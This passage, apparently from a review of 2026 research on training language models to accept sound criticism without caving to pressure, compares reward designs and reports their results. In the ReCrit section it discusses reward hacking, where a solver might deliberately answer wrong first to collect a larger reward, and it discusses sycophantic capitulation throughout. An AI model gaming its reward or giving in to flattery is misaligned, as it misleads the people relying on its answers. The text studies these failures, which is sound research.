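Shapira and colleagues found a similar trade-off in larger models by prompting Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6 not to defer to the user. The prompts mentioned only the user, but the models also became less willing to follow reliable sources, and the two effects were closely correlated (0.87). In two small open models, the researchers deleted 1,000 weights that supported deference to users, about one in ten million. The models' general abilities remained largely intact, but they accepted fewer valid corrections from reliable sources. Neither experiment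 involved further training, so both offer only indirect evidence of what training would do to a large model.

Some of the trade-off may come from giving the model too little space to think. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that the measured size of the trade-off depends on how much a model can write before answering. An empty challenge can be useful feedback when the model has room to reason, presumably because it prompts the model to recheck its answer.

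### Rewarding the change between two answers

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ReCrit*, built the distinction between repair and capitulation into the reward. The solver answers a science question, receives feedback and answers again. The reward depends on both answers:

| First answer | Second answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | +1.0 |
| Right | Right | +0.6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.1 |
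| Right | Wrong | −1.0 |

The feedback may oppose the answer, support it or neutrally ask the solver to verify it. The software chooses among these at random, so the tone is unrelated to whether the answer is right. A solver that changes its answer whenever the user sounds doubtful will lose as many points on right answers as the rule allows.

The rule also favours caution. If the first answer was right, ending on a right answer instead of a wrong one is worth 1.6 points (0.6 + 1.0). If it was wrong, the difference is 1.1 points (1.0 + 0.1). On a question with two options, a solver that is p sure of its first answer should therefore switch only if

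(1 − p) × 1.1 > p × 1.6

which means when p is below about 41%. A reward for the final answer alone would put the threshold at 50%.

A solver gets a higher reward for a wrong answer followed by a right one than for two right answers, so it could increase its reward by getting the first one wrong on purpose. Xu and colleagues concentrated the training on the second answer, and their results show little sign of this behavior. Average first-answer accuracy rose from 45.3% to 46.6% for Qwen3.5-9B and fell from 39.2% to 37.9% for Qwen3.5-4B.

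Accuracy after feedback rose from 45.4% to 55.6% for the 9B model and from 38.2% to 51.5% for the 4B model, averaged over chemistry, biology and earth science. Adding the parts of the system one at a time shows where the 9B model's gain came from:

| System | Wrong to right, share of all questions | Right to wrong, share of all questions | Accuracy after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.8% | 2.7% | 45.4% |
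| Reward for the final answer only | 3.9% | 3.7% | 45.0% |
| Reward for the change between answers | 7.5% | 3.3% | 50.1% |
| With the weights above | 7.3% | 2.2% | 51.2% |
| With more emphasis on the second answer | 8.1% | 1.7% | 53.0% |
| With a finalisation model | 13.5% | 4.6% | 55.6% |

Rewarding the final answer increased repairs and capitulations almost equally. By the fifth row, the solver was repairing about 15% of its wrong answers, up from 5%, and abandoning about 4% of its right ones, down from 6%. This is the selectivity that Ma and colleagues asked for. The last step added a second model of the same size, which read the candidate answers, reasoned briefly and chose one. Repairs rose again, but so did the loss of right answers, to about 10%. Some of the headline gain therefore comes from another attempt at the question and is weak evidence of how the solver handles criticism.

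The small penalty for staying wrong also needed tuning. Raising it from 0 to 0.1 increased repairs, but at 0.4, repairs fell sharply and capitulations rose.

None of the feedback contained an argument, so the solver could only recheck its own work. In one example, a request to verify the reasoning led it to notice that it had ranked two chemicals in the wrong order. The training improved its judgement of when to revise, but Xu and colleagues didn't test whether it could distinguish a sound objection from a detailed but mistaken one. The training questions came from the same scientific fields as the test, so it's also unknown whether the improvement transfers to other subjects.

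### Learning from a teacher who knows the answer

In *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026) trained models on substantive criticism by turning maths problems into dialogues between a student model and a teacher model. The teacher can be a copy of the student because only the teacher sees the solution. After each wrong answer, the teacher explains the mistake without revealing the answer, and the student tries again. The student earns 1 point if it gets the right answer before the turns run out and 0 otherwise.

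Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards a single answer, improved Gemma 3 12B's first answers about as much as training on dialogues did. But the lead of the model trained on dialogues grew with each round of feedback, so it had learned to use the teacher's feedback better. Gemini 2.5 Flash, also trained on dialogues, almost matched the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro on a difficult applied maths benchmark.

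On one differential equation problem, the original Flash gave the same wrong formula three times. After the first hint it wrote "I think I should stick with my answer", and after the second it repeated the formula without any visible thinking. The trained version changed its assumption about the solution after each hint and found the right formula on its third attempt.

The skill transferred to other subjects. With a teacher available, Flash's average score on abstract puzzles, programming and linguistics problems rose from 31.9% to 38.9%, although linguistics accounted for two thirds of the gain. On ten tasks without a teacher, including Wordle, poker and maze navigation, the average rose by about 5 points. Code editing got slightly worse. Ordinary reinforcement learning on maths did not raise the average on either set of tasks.

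Klissarov and colleagues also trained the student to predict the teacher's comments without seeing the solution. At test time the student could criticise its own attempts, and it did better this way than a model that received help from the informed teacher. Learning to write criticism might also help a model judge criticism from others, but the researchers didn't test this.

The teacher gave feedback only after wrong answers, so the student never had a reason to defend its answer. The training therefore contained only the second of the two notebook cases. The teacher almost never revealed the correct answer, so the student couldn't copy it, but it could safely treat every objection as justified. Tayal and colleagues warn that models trained with critiques in their context may learn to follow even incorrect ones. Klissarov and colleagues leave open whether their method encourages sycophancy.

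In another of their examples, the teacher says that a term doesn't belong in an equation. The trained model first notes that the equation seems correct according to its earlier analysis, then rescales the variables and concludes "The user was right." The mathematics was sound in this case, but the training leaves open whether the model would have looked as hard for a way to agree with a mistaken teacher.

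### Using criticism only during training

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, used criticism for a different purpose. They wanted the model to answer correctly the first time, with no critic present. Llama 3.1 8B attempted a problem, a much larger model criticised the attempt, and Llama tried again. The first of their two methods trains Llama to give the improved second answer as soon as it sees the problem. Each second answer receives a weight:

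weight = reward for the second answer − average reward for first answers

Each second answer's weight is its score (1 if right, 0 if wrong) minus the average score of first answers. If a quarter of first answers are right, a right second answer gets a weight of +0.75 and a wrong one gets −0.25. Subtracting the average score of second answers is more common, but it would fail when the critic is very good. If every second answer were right, all the weights would be zero and the model would learn nothing.

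The second method trains the model to predict the criticism. Both beat ordinary reinforcement learning:

| Task | Original model | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Learning from second answers | Predicting the criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles about liars and truth-tellers | 5.8% | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| MATH-500 | 37.6% | 52.6% | 54.8% | 56.7% |

Learning from second answers worked less well when the researchers replaced the detailed criticism with a statement that the answer was correct or incorrect, so the content of the criticism was useful. But these scores measure the model's first answers, so they don't show whether it became better at accepting or rejecting criticism. A developer who wants fewer mistakes would choose this kind of training, but there is more reason to train on dialogues if the goal is a model that users can correct.

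### Learning from a weaker critic

All these methods rely on a strong critic or an answer key, and people who oversee very capable models may have neither. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a weaker model can still help. Qwen3-1.7B solved 40.0% of 60 AIME problems by itself. When it criticised the answers of Qwen3-8B, the stronger model's score rose from 71.7% to 75.0%, a gain of two problems. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, criticism from a 3.8-billion-parameter model raised the score of Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, from 61.6% to 72.1%. The researchers didn't ask the stronger models to revise without a critique, so some of these gains may come from the second attempt.

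To see what happens when the weak critic is wrong, they looked back over Phi-4's revisions. They called a critique the "best" if it had preceded a change from wrong to right, and the "worst" if it had preceded a change from right to wrong. They then reused one critique per question with every first answer. These are the shares of questions where at least one of four final answers was right:

| Critique | Graduate-level science (GPQA) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
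|---|---|---|
| None | 74.8% | 72.3% |
| A separate critique of each answer | 77.3% | 84.6% |
| Best critique, reused | 80.3% | 86.0% |
| Random critique, reused | 72.2% | 83.0% |
| Worst critique, reused | 68.2% | 81.6% |

On the science questions, Phi-4 scored lower with the worst critiques than with no criticism, so it couldn't reliably recognise bad advice from a weaker model. The harm may be greater than the score shows, because the score doesn't fall when a critique makes a correct answer wrong if any of the other three answers is right. On IFEval, even the worst critiques helped, perhaps because any reminder to check the instructions is useful.

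For training, Jin and colleagues kept only critiques that were relevant and led to a right answer. They then trained the strong model to write the same response without the critique as it would have written with it. Phi-4's average on IFEval rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. On 121 held-out science questions, Qwen3-4B's score rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, but fell to 39.3% by the end of training.

The filter removes misleading critiques, so the model doesn't learn to reject them itself. It also requires someone to know which revised answers are right, but a weak overseer is assumed not to know this. As with Song and colleagues' methods, the final test measured answers without a critic.

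### How far the tests went

| Training method | Tested on misleading criticism | Tested on new subjects | Most capable model trained | What improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced persuasion | Yes, including arguments | Trivia to common sense | Llama 3.1 70B | Choosing between two answers |
| Pressure and evidence together | Wrong suggestions, but no wrong evidence | No | 8-billion-parameter models | Both rates, in some models and tasks |
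| Reward for the change between answers | Objections without arguments | No | Qwen3.5-9B | Deciding when to revise |
| Teacher dialogues | No | Maths to programming, puzzles and games | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Successful revision |
| Text feedback during training | No | Between maths sets and kinds of writing | Llama 3.1 8B | First answers |
| Filtered weak critiques | Only before training | No | Phi-4 (14B) | First answers |

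None of these studies trained a large current model. The balanced persuasion experiment is the only one that both trained and tested models on good and bad arguments, and it dates from 2024.

A small change to the dialogues with a teacher could fill much of the gap. The teacher would sometimes object to a right answer, or give a mistaken reason for rejecting a wrong one, in the same style as its good advice. For example, if a notebook solver answered 398 when the correct answer was 408, the teacher might tell it that 24 × 7 is 148, when it is actually 168. The solver would reach the correct answer only if it redid the multiplication, since copying the correction and ignoring it would both leave it with a wrong answer.
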